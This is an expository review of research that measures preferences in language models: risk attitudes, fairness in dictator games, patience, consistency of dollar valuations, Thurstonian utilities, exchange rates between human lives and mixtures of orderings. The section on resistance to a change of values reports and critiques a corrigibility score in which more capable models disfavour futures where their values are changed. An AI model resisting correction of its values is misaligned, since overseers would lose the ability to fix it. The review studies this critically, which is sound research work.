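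Position bias affected the models' choices between different portfolios as well as identical ones. Buchanan and Foster argue that failures of reflexivity are harmless, because it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios an investor gets. They showed seven models each pair of portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio had more return and the other less risk, the models chose the same position both times in 14% of pairs. For pairs constructed to be about equally good, the figure was 42%. The high transitivity scores don't reflect this bias because the researchers calculated them after averaging over both orders, whereas a user who asks once presents the portfolios in only one order.

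To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function with one unknown parameter:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means that the model is risk-averse. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3. The formula predicts that a model with a β below about 0.0056 will choose a portfolio with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35% over one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%. It therefore predicts that Qwen will take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

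However, Ministral's β fell to 0.004 when the researchers described the portfolios in a compact list, and also when they reworded the question neutrally. At that value, the formula predicts that Ministral will take the riskier portfolio too. The compact list made Llama 3.1 (8B) almost neutral to risk. These shifts are about as large as the differences between models, so a β measured with one prompt does not reliably predict how a model will invest under another. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before choosing, position bias grew stronger in all four and changed direction in one.

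They also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen β by adjusting its weights until its logit gaps matched the gaps the formula implied. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their own standard errors put both outside. The close match is still good evidence that the method can recover a utility function when one exists. Training on the formula alone left the models sensitive to a third, worse portfolio, with scores of 0.36 and 0.59 on that index. The scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80 only when the researchers also trained directly for this kind of consistency.

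### Fair splits and impatient job seekers

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied choices that, unlike an investor's choice of portfolio, also affect someone else. In their version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money and keeps the rest. If B refuses the offer, A keeps everything, so a Player A that cares only about its own money should offer nothing. Most of the openly available models in the experiment offered close to half, but Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

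The researchers explained these offers with a utility function adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share that A keeps. The α term is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the β term (unrelated to the β for risk) is a penalty for giving away more than half. Below an equal split, raising the offer by one point lowers A's share by one point but reduces the α penalty by 2α points. The best offer is therefore half if α is above 1/2 and zero if α is below 1/2. Random noise of size λ accounts for offers in between.

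Cook and colleagues estimate α at about 1.5 to 3.7 for all but two of the models, and they cite human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two penalties. But offers alone don't determine the exact sizes of the models' penalties, because setting α and β both to 1.5 with noise of 1/3 predicts the same offers as α = 1, β = 0.5 and noise of 1/6. The offers do show that α is above 1/2 for models whose offers cluster around an equal split. This supports the claim that these models are more averse to unequal splits than the average person, but not the claim about how much more.

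Even this aversion depended on the model's role. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised Player A, it recommended offering about 1% of the pot. When the prompt described the game in the third person and told the model to play as A, it offered about 44%. Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount but will get the full price if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs match Player A's, but offers generally moved towards zero.

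The models may have no stable preference for fairness, or they may treat the two situations as different. A fair-minded person could split a windfall with a stranger and still refuse to give an institutional buyer a discount. Disguising the game may also stop models from recognising it. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, some models cited research on bargaining games, so an even split may partly reflect training text about how people play.

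The same researchers tried to measure patience, which matters because small errors about how an agent discounts the future can ruin attempts to infer its goals. They told a model that it was unemployed and received a daily benefit. Each day it could accept a permanent job at a stated wage or wait for another offer. A more patient agent holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage an agent will accept reveals its discount factor.

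Average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, a dollar ten days away is worth 11 cents today, so the models appeared far more impatient than people. The estimates also varied widely for the same model and prompt, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Some choices made no sense for any discount factor, such as accepting a job that paid less than the benefit. Larger models did better, but the results suggest that most of these models didn't have a single discount factor.

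### Whether dollar answers add up

People increasingly use language models to turn a description of what they want into numbers that other software can act on. A travel program might ask a model how much its user would pay for each flight and then book the best deal. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such numbers are consistent with one another. The models judged on behalf of a described person, so the results don't concern the models' own preferences.

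The test asks the model how much the user would pay for each option, and how much the preferred option's price could rise before the user stopped preferring it. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $400, and the model's answers to the first question are $350 for A and $500 for B. Buying A would leave the user $50 better off and buying B would leave them $100 better off, so B's price could rise by $50. If the model's answer to the second question is $20, its answers don't fit one set of dollar values.

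This reasoning assumes that the utility of an offer is the item's value minus its price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. Ford and colleagues made no other assumptions about the values. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, and asked each question 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of product and customer description. For each group, they looked for the dollar values that best fitted a model's average answers.

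Five of the six models failed the test in all nine groups. Qwen 3.6 failed in only four, but its answers fitted no better on average than those of most other models. Its answers also varied more when the same question was repeated, which makes inconsistency harder to detect. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers, so a program could book a different flight depending on which kind of question it asked the model.

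Ford and colleagues also replaced one large change, such as a much shorter flight, with a series of small ones. The payments for the small steps should add up to the payment for the large one. Depending on the model, the average mismatch was between 0.5% and 8% of the price with two steps, and between 10% and 36% with sixteen. They tested only four such series, but the result is a reason for caution when building a long chain of trades from a model's answers.

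People might fail this test as well. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, and people's answers about what they would pay also depend on how the question is asked. A person with a tight budget may have good reasons to break the quasi-linear assumption. Someone with only $200 can't pay more than that for a luxury hotel room, however much better it is than a cheap one. So failing the test doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood its user, but software should not treat the two kinds of answer as interchangeable when a model fails.

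### What a dollar means to a model

An agent can pass a budget test without caring about money, because the test only checks whether its choices are consistent. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. It also buys less of a good when the price rises. But it would behave the same way with play money, or if someone threw the goods away afterwards.

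The models had no real stake in these experiments. GPT-3.5 never received the meat or the tomatoes, and the pots in the dictator game were imaginary. The experiments therefore measured stated preferences, even though economists call the method "revealed preference". Cook and colleagues accept this limit, writing that language models don't want anything and using utility functions only to describe how the models behave.

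Money gives people a stake in a choice because they could spend it on other things. A person who pays $50 more for a shorter flight gives up whatever else the $50 would have bought, so the payment is evidence of how much the time matters to them. Economists can also ask how much compensation would make someone accept a longer commute, or add up what different people would pay for a new road to help decide whether it is worth building. Adding up payments gives more weight to the rich, but it provides a common unit for comparing people, which utilities do not.

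Without a currency that matters to the agent, each experiment has its own scale. A model's aversion to risk, its dislike of unequal splits and its impatience can each be measured, but the three numbers don't show which concern the model would sacrifice for the others. Researchers also cannot measure how strongly a model objects to an outcome by asking what payment would make up for it. Lotteries need no currency, but unless their outcomes matter to the agent, its choices are only stated preferences.

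An agent that spends its user's money faces real prices, but the user bears the loss from a bad purchase. A fixed allowance for computing time would be closer to a real budget, because wasting it could stop the agent from finishing its task. The agent's spending would then show what computing time is worth for that task, not what the agent prefers overall. Some researchers therefore use other units, calculating exchange rates between outcomes such as human lives, and others create different stakes by making models do the work they choose.

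## Fitting a utility function to outcomes that have no price

Mazeika and colleagues tried to put very different outcomes on a single scale without relying on money. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. A sum of money was just another outcome to compare, so the method did not require the model to have any use for money. They tested 18 openly available models and 5 proprietary ones. The strongest of these, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best models.

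### From A-or-B answers to a scale

Each prompt presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with one letter. The researchers collected 20 answers for each pair, 10 in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, which would have been expensive to test in full. The researchers used 8,965 of them, about 7%, and picked them in stages:

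1. Pair outcomes at random so that each appears in two comparisons, and fit a first set of utilities to the answers.
2. Among the untested pairs, find those whose fitted utilities are closest together and whose outcomes have had the fewest comparisons so far.
3. Ask about 500 of these pairs, adding random ones if too few qualify, and fit the utilities again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of pairs runs out.

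The most useful comparisons are between outcomes that the agent values about equally. When it values one outcome much more than the other, its choice is easy to predict, so observing that choice adds little information about its utilities.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The agent picks whichever outcome draws the higher utility, so the probability of choosing x over y is:

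P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak's utility has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while a coffee mug's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the standard deviations were only 0.3 and 0.4, the same means would give Φ(1), or 84%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the Thurstonian model can therefore allow for a language model's choices being less consistent for some outcomes than for others.

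### How well one scale fits

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on random pairs left out of the fitting. The same procedure predicted 50.3% for a simulated agent that answered at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, choosing its favoured outcome in an average of 90.3% of the answers for a pair, compared with 58.7% for the random agent. (The random agent scores above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.) Across models, the fit improved with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

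The researchers looked for preference cycles by sampling sets of three outcomes. They report that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. An agent that chose between each pair with one coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets. GPT-4o may not be among the models below 1%. The researchers give its log probability of a cycle as −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10 and higher if it is natural.

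Random answers are an easy standard to beat, though. Many of the outcomes on the list are clearly good or clearly bad, and a model can prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike without having a detailed ranking. Just separating good outcomes from bad ones would prevent many cycles and predict many of the held-out answers.

The same problem affects the robustness checks. The researchers repeated the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typos, with different wording, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. But a correlation across such varied outcomes mostly reflects the large gaps between them, so it could stay high even if two similar outcomes, such as saving people in two different countries, swapped ranks.

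### What it means to always answer "A"

When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this position bias into a 50% preference for each outcome. A critic could object that this treats a bias toward a letter as indifference between the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues reply in an appendix that models that aren't allowed to say they are indifferent express it by choosing the same letter in both orders. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and various sums of money. It preferred the car to $1,000 and preferred $10,000 to the car, whichever option came first. With $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out answers.

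This is good evidence that position matters mainly when two outcomes are close in value, but it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent between them. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 but have a stronger bias towards the letter A, so that averaging hides a real preference. Or it might be unable to rank the two, like the person who can't compare the loss of the pyramids with the loss of the giant panda.

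Philosophers distinguish indifference from an inability to compare by making one option slightly better. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,001 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" at $3,500 regardless of which option was labeled "A", exact indifference would be a poor explanation. The published example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or unable to compare. The Thurstonian model can't represent an inability to compare because it places every outcome on the same scale.

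### Lotteries, plans and paintings

Utilities that fit pairwise choices well may not predict other kinds of choice. Mazeika and colleagues first tested this with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They had each model compare lotteries with other outcomes, fitted a utility to each lottery, and compared that utility with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's prizes. The difference between the two shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87.

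The difference also shrank, but less steeply, for events whose probabilities the models had to judge. For example, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average over individual candidates.

The lottery result is more informative than the good fit, because utilities fitted to choice frequencies needn't behave like utilities measured with gambles. But it doesn't show that the models maximise expected utility. A model that valued every lottery somewhere between its best and worst prizes would also come fairly close to the expected utilities, especially when the odds are even.

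The researchers also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. If a model values hard work for its results, its utility for each starting point should match the average utility of the endings, weighted by their likelihood from that starting point. The match was closer in larger models. It was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made promotion less likely. This is consistent with models that have learned what hard work usually leads to, but also with models that were merely trained on a lot of text praising it.

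The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from a model's activations. The probes did little better than guessing for small models, but for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, they predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Gilg and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they also changed Gemma's choices by altering its activations.

Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They separately measured the model's utility for saving each painting and counted how often its answer named the painting with the highest utility. This "utility maximisation" score rose with capability and passed 60% for the largest models.

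A score above 60% is well above chance if there are more than a few paintings. It shows that a model's preferences carry over from one question format to another. But these were stated preferences, since no painting was at risk. A model that associates the museum with one famous painting might name it in both formats even if it had no tendency to act on that preference.

### Resistance to a change of values

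If a model has a utility function, it may also have preferences about keeping it. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with what they call a corrigibility score. In AI safety, a corrigible agent is one that accepts correction, including changes to its goals. The score is calculated from the model's own utilities in four steps:

1. Take two outcomes and note which one the model prefers.
2. Write a new outcome, a "reversal", which describes a future in which the model prefers the other one.
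3. Record the severity of the reversal, which is the current difference in utility between the two outcomes.
4. Fit utilities to the reversals along with the ordinary outcomes, and calculate the correlation between each reversal's severity and its utility.

Suppose a model gives a utility of 2 to a cure for a disease and −1 to a coffee mug. A future in which it prefers the mug to the cure is a reversal with a severity of 3. The model's score is the correlation between the severity of reversals and the utility it gives them, so the score is negative if it tends to give lower utility to more severe reversals. These scores fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.64, so the more capable models more consistently gave lower utility to larger changes in their values.

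The researchers call this pattern concerning but add that it doesn't indicate that present models actively resist such changes. The measurement doesn't establish even the milder conclusion that larger models want to keep their values because those values are their own. A model could rate a future badly simply because a system that prefers a mug to a cure would make terrible decisions. The reversals also describe a change of preference rather than a developer correcting a mistake, which a model might welcome. Noisy answers pull any correlation towards zero, so part of the trend may arise because larger models answer more consistently.

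### How many American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between human lives. The calculation starts with outcomes that combine a group with a number, such as 10 or 100 people from Japan being saved from a terminal illness. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a Thurstonian utility to every outcome, without assuming that more lives are better.
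2. For each group X, fit a curve through the utilities of the different numbers of people, N:

   U(N) = a ln N + b

3. Discard any group whose utilities lie too far from its curve.
4. For any two groups, find the numbers of people at which their curves give the same utility.

The slope a measures how much utility rises with the number of lives, and b is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 = 0. To find how many American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, set the two curves equal:

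N = exp( (b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US )

Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the US. Then N = exp(1.15 / 0.5) = exp(2.3), which is about 10. These coefficients are invented, but they give the ratio reported by Mazeika and colleagues, who describe GPT-4o as willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Small changes to the coefficients have large effects on the answer:

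| Change to the example | Difference in b | a for Japan | a for the US | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Half the difference in b | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Half the slopes | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 99 |
| Steeper slope for the US | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.8 |

The exponential turns modest differences in utility into large exchange rates. If the square root in the Thurstonian formula is 1, a utility difference of 1.15 means the model chooses to save one Japanese person over one American 87% of the time, and the exchange rate is 10. Halving the difference to 0.575 lowers these figures to 72% and about 3.

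When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. With the coefficients in the last row, one Japanese life is worth 6.8 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives are worth about 2,150 American lives, or just over two each.

Another problem is that the slopes depend on how reliably the model chooses to save more people. The slope is steep if the model nearly always saves ten people over one from the same country, and shallow if it often saves the one instead. The third row shows the effect of a shallow slope on the ratio. A large exchange rate may therefore reflect a strong preference between countries, a weak response to the number of people saved, or both.

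### What the ratio says about the model

Mazeika and colleagues treat the exchange rates as evidence of values that a model doesn't report. GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, but it may deny such a preference when asked directly. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In the earlier version of their paper, they reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

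The claim that GPT-4o "is willing to trade" lives goes well beyond the calculation. Taken literally, it implies that GPT-4o would let nine Americans die to save one Japanese person if it controlled a scarce medicine. The researchers observed nothing like this. They fitted utilities to one-letter answers, fitted curves to those utilities, and found where the curves had the same height. Finding out what GPT-4o would do with the medicine would require putting it in a realistic version of that situation and observing its choices.

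Because the prompt presents each option as an observation about the world, a model can also interpret the question as being about which news is better. News that 100 people in a country have recovered from an illness implies that 100 people there were ill, and how surprising or encouraging the news is depends on prior beliefs about the country. A preference for one piece of news therefore need not mean that the people in it matter more to the model.

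Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their prompts don't specify a baseline, so a model that believed cancer had already been cured might give a low utility to hearing that it had been. They report little distortion in practice. But the exchange rates changed a great deal in an independent rerun in which each option stated that one group would be saved and the other would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, which suggests a real difference in how GPT-4o responds to them, but not one that supports a figure of ten to one.

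*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings about countries did not replicate when the model could express no preference.

### The same people under two names

The blog post *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025) applied a similar method to newer models from several developers and also found large exchange rates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving a white person from terminal illness was worth one eighth as much as saving a black person and one eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's values for most racial groups were almost equal, but its value for white people was a twentieth of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results much like GPT-5's. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, with a woman worth about 1.5 men for Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than four for GPT-5 Mini.

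Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating people equally across race and sex. Arctotherium suspects that its developer, xAI, did this deliberately, and doubts that the other companies intended their models' results.

The results are unlikely to be just noise, because the pattern is similar across developers, but they are hard to interpret as the value of people's lives. In Claude Haiku 4.5's results, "undocumented immigrants" had the highest value of any immigration category, more than 40 times that of native-born Americans. "Illegal aliens" ranked second from last, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so they should have received roughly the same value if the utilities measured how much Haiku valued those people.

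A more natural explanation is that the model responds to the words' connotations. "Undocumented" tends to appear in sympathetic writing about immigrants and "illegal alien" in hostile writing, and a short prompt with two labels and two numbers contains little other information. This could still matter in practice, since a model that screens applications or summarises complaints also reads such labels. But it would be a bias in how the model handles language, and a developer would need different tests and remedies for it.

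The exchange rates also reportedly move much closer to one to one when a model can reason before it answers. Since current models usually reason before difficult decisions, rates based on immediate one-letter answers may be weak evidence of how those models would decide a case involving actual lives.

### Rewriting a model's utilities

If a model's utilities are undesirable, a developer might try to change them directly. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility control. In their main example, politics, they measured utilities for 150 US policy proposals and found that most models clustered closely together, which they describe as consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. They chose to replace these utilities with the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group of people selected by lot to represent the public and deliberate on a contested issue.

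The assembly was a simulation. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens whose age, sex, ethnicity, job, income, marital status and home state came from US census data. The researchers assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes, and the share of votes for an outcome became the target probability, p. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to minimise:

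−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the smaller model gives to the two answers, and p is the share of citizens who voted for A. If four of the six citizens chose A, the loss is smallest when the model answers "A" two thirds of the time. A second term penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. It also moved away from the cluster of other models on the policy proposals. Its utility maximisation score, which measures how often its answers to open-ended questions match its highest utility, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still mostly used its utilities, although even before training its answers matched only about a third of the time.

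The rise in agreement shows that a developer can change a model's answers to questions of this kind. It is less certain how far the change extends, because the test mostly used new pairings of outcomes that the model had already seen in training. The researchers made 12,746 questions from only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, and they set aside a fifth of the questions for testing.

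The target also falls short of what a real citizen assembly would provide, because the simulated citizens voted without discussing the issues and the prompt treated the two parties differently. It told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. Both instructions would tend to move the votes to the right, so some of the reduction in measured bias may reflect the prompt's wording rather than what a representative group of Americans would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and say that using language models instead of human participants makes it unsuitable as a production tool.

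## Testing whether one ordering explains inconsistent choices

Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model has a single ranking of outcomes and that any answers that depart from it are noise. The model might instead have several rankings, each consistent in itself, and use different ones on different occasions. Averaging many answers recovers the model's ranking if the inconsistency is noise, but if it comes from several rankings, the average can be a ranking that the model never uses.

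### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Suppose a model uses three orderings of A, B and C, each a third of the time:

| Ordering in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | A | B | A |
| B > C > A | B | B | C |
| C > A > B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

Each ordering is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century, and it can arise in the same way in one model's repeated answers.

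The cycle breaks a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the condition requires that:

P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) )

In the example, the left-hand side is 1/3 and the right-hand side is 2/3. A Bradley–Terry model always meets the condition, because the chance of choosing one outcome over another rises with the gap between their utilities, and the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same is true of a broad family of models in which choices depend only on the gap in utility. Replacing the logistic curve with a differently shaped one therefore doesn't help explain a violation.

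### A test on seven models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for violations in seven openly available models. The models answered four kinds of question: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The driving dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that has collected human answers to them. Each kind of question used 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each, with random letters as labels.

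The test compares these answers with what a single ordering would produce:

1. Give each item a score equal to the average frequency with which the model chose it over the others.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference in their scores. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve. In each set, measure how far P(A over C) falls short of strong stochastic transitivity, on average over all triples.
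4. Check whether the shortfall in the real answers is larger than in the simulations.

It was larger for nearly every model and dataset. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each wording and presentation order, and the violations remained. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

Fixing the presentation order does not remove position bias, however. Suppose a model's utilities for items 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and being shown first adds 1 to an item's utility. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, the Bradley–Terry formula gives item 1 a 56% chance against item 2, item 2 a 56% chance against item 3, and item 3 a 62% chance against item 1. The more likely choices form a cycle even though the utilities give a single ordering. Averaging over both presentation orders removes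 a constant position bias. The main test did this, but it also pooled the four wordings, so neither version avoids both position bias and pooling.

Another weakness is that the researchers labelled each pair of jokes with two random letters and kept those letters for every comparison of that pair. If a model tends to answer "Q" rather than "F", the joke labelled Q gains an advantage that repeating the comparison can't average out, and the test may count the result as a violation. The researchers did not test for label effects separately.

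### What a violation rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the answers under any independent and identically distributed noise. That condition matters because the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own standard deviation. Chawla and colleagues also write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this model can violate it.

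Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The Thurstonian formula then gives:

| Choice | Difference in means | Combined standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.14 | almost 100% |
| B over C | 1 | 10 | 54% |
| A over C | 2 | 10 | 58% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be almost 100%. This agent violates it badly, even though it has one ordering, because it is very uncertain about C. A language model could easily be like this if it knew a lot about some outcomes and little about others.

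If a Thurstonian model with independent noise chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must still choose A over C at least as often as the less frequent of those two choices. A majority cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, violates this weaker condition, called moderate stochastic transitivity. Such a cycle also rules out every other model with a single ordering in which the better outcome wins at least half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They don't report how common such cycles were, so their test doesn't show how many of the violations unequal noise could explain.

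### Counting the orderings

Their second method fits several orderings directly. A mixture Bradley–Terry model gives the agent several sets of utilities, called components, and has it pick one at random for each choice. The version that Chawla and colleagues used also lets the agent sometimes toss a coin:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(uₖ(A) − uₖ(B)))) ]

Here πₖ is how often the agent uses component k, uₖ is that component's utility function, and αₖ is how often it tosses a coin instead of following uₖ. The researchers allowed up to five components and summarised each fit by its effective number of orderings:

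exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ )

Two components used equally often give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4, because the second component hardly matters.

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
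| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

One ordering was enough, or very nearly enough, to explain the choices in nine of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. On the moral dilemmas, one ordering was enough for Gemma 4, which protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. The human answers split into three components. The largest, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma 4's ordering, while the second, with a weight of 26%, protected high-status people such as doctors and executives.

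Gemma 4 also failed the earlier test on the same dilemmas, with a typical excess of 3.3 percentage points. The two methods therefore give conflicting results on whether one ordering is enough. Something other than a mixture, such as unequal noise or label effects, may have caused its violations, and possibly those of other models.

The best evidence for the mixture is that it often predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting better than a single Bradley–Terry model did, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Random labels can't explain this, since a label effect on one pair doesn't help predict another. But the researchers compared the mixture only with Bradley–Terry models. They didn't test a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which might also have improved the predictions. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated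 across items.

The components are also hard to interpret as competing values, because they appear on factual questions too. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its components and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and similar confusion could contribute to the results on moral questions.

The largest counts are the least certain, because in simulations the method worked well with up to three orderings but worse with five, and DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five. Even exact choice frequencies may fit more than one mixture. For example, an agent that picks each item in every pair half the time could be indifferent, or it could use one ordering half the time and its reverse the other half. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of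 two Bradley–Terry models over at least five items is identifiable except in rare cases like this one, but their proof doesn't cover larger mixtures.

### Cycles that no mixture can produce

A mixture of orderings can't explain every inconsistency either. Suppose 80% of an agent's orderings put A above B, and 80% put B above C. At least 60% must then do both, and all of those put A above C. In general, any mixture has to satisfy:

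P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The voting example is exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. No mixture of orderings can produce a cycle in which all three majorities are larger than two thirds. Adding noise to each ordering doesn't change this limit, because an ordering with Bradley–Terry noise is itself a mixture of fixed orderings.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models chose the worse of two wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles. The wrongs came in six groups, from more to less severe, and the researchers presented each pair within a group in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the probability of each choice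 directly from the models' output, so there was no sampling noise.

The majority choices fitted a single ordering in 36 of the 60 sets (60%), while a mixture of orderings fitted only 13 (22%). This is strong evidence against the idea that models generally choose among several consistent rankings, although the test is strict. A model with choice probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% follows one ordering almost perfectly but still fails, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, just over the limit of 1.

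Position bias probably also contributed to the failures, because each set used only one presentation order. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order, but as the second least bad in the reversed order.

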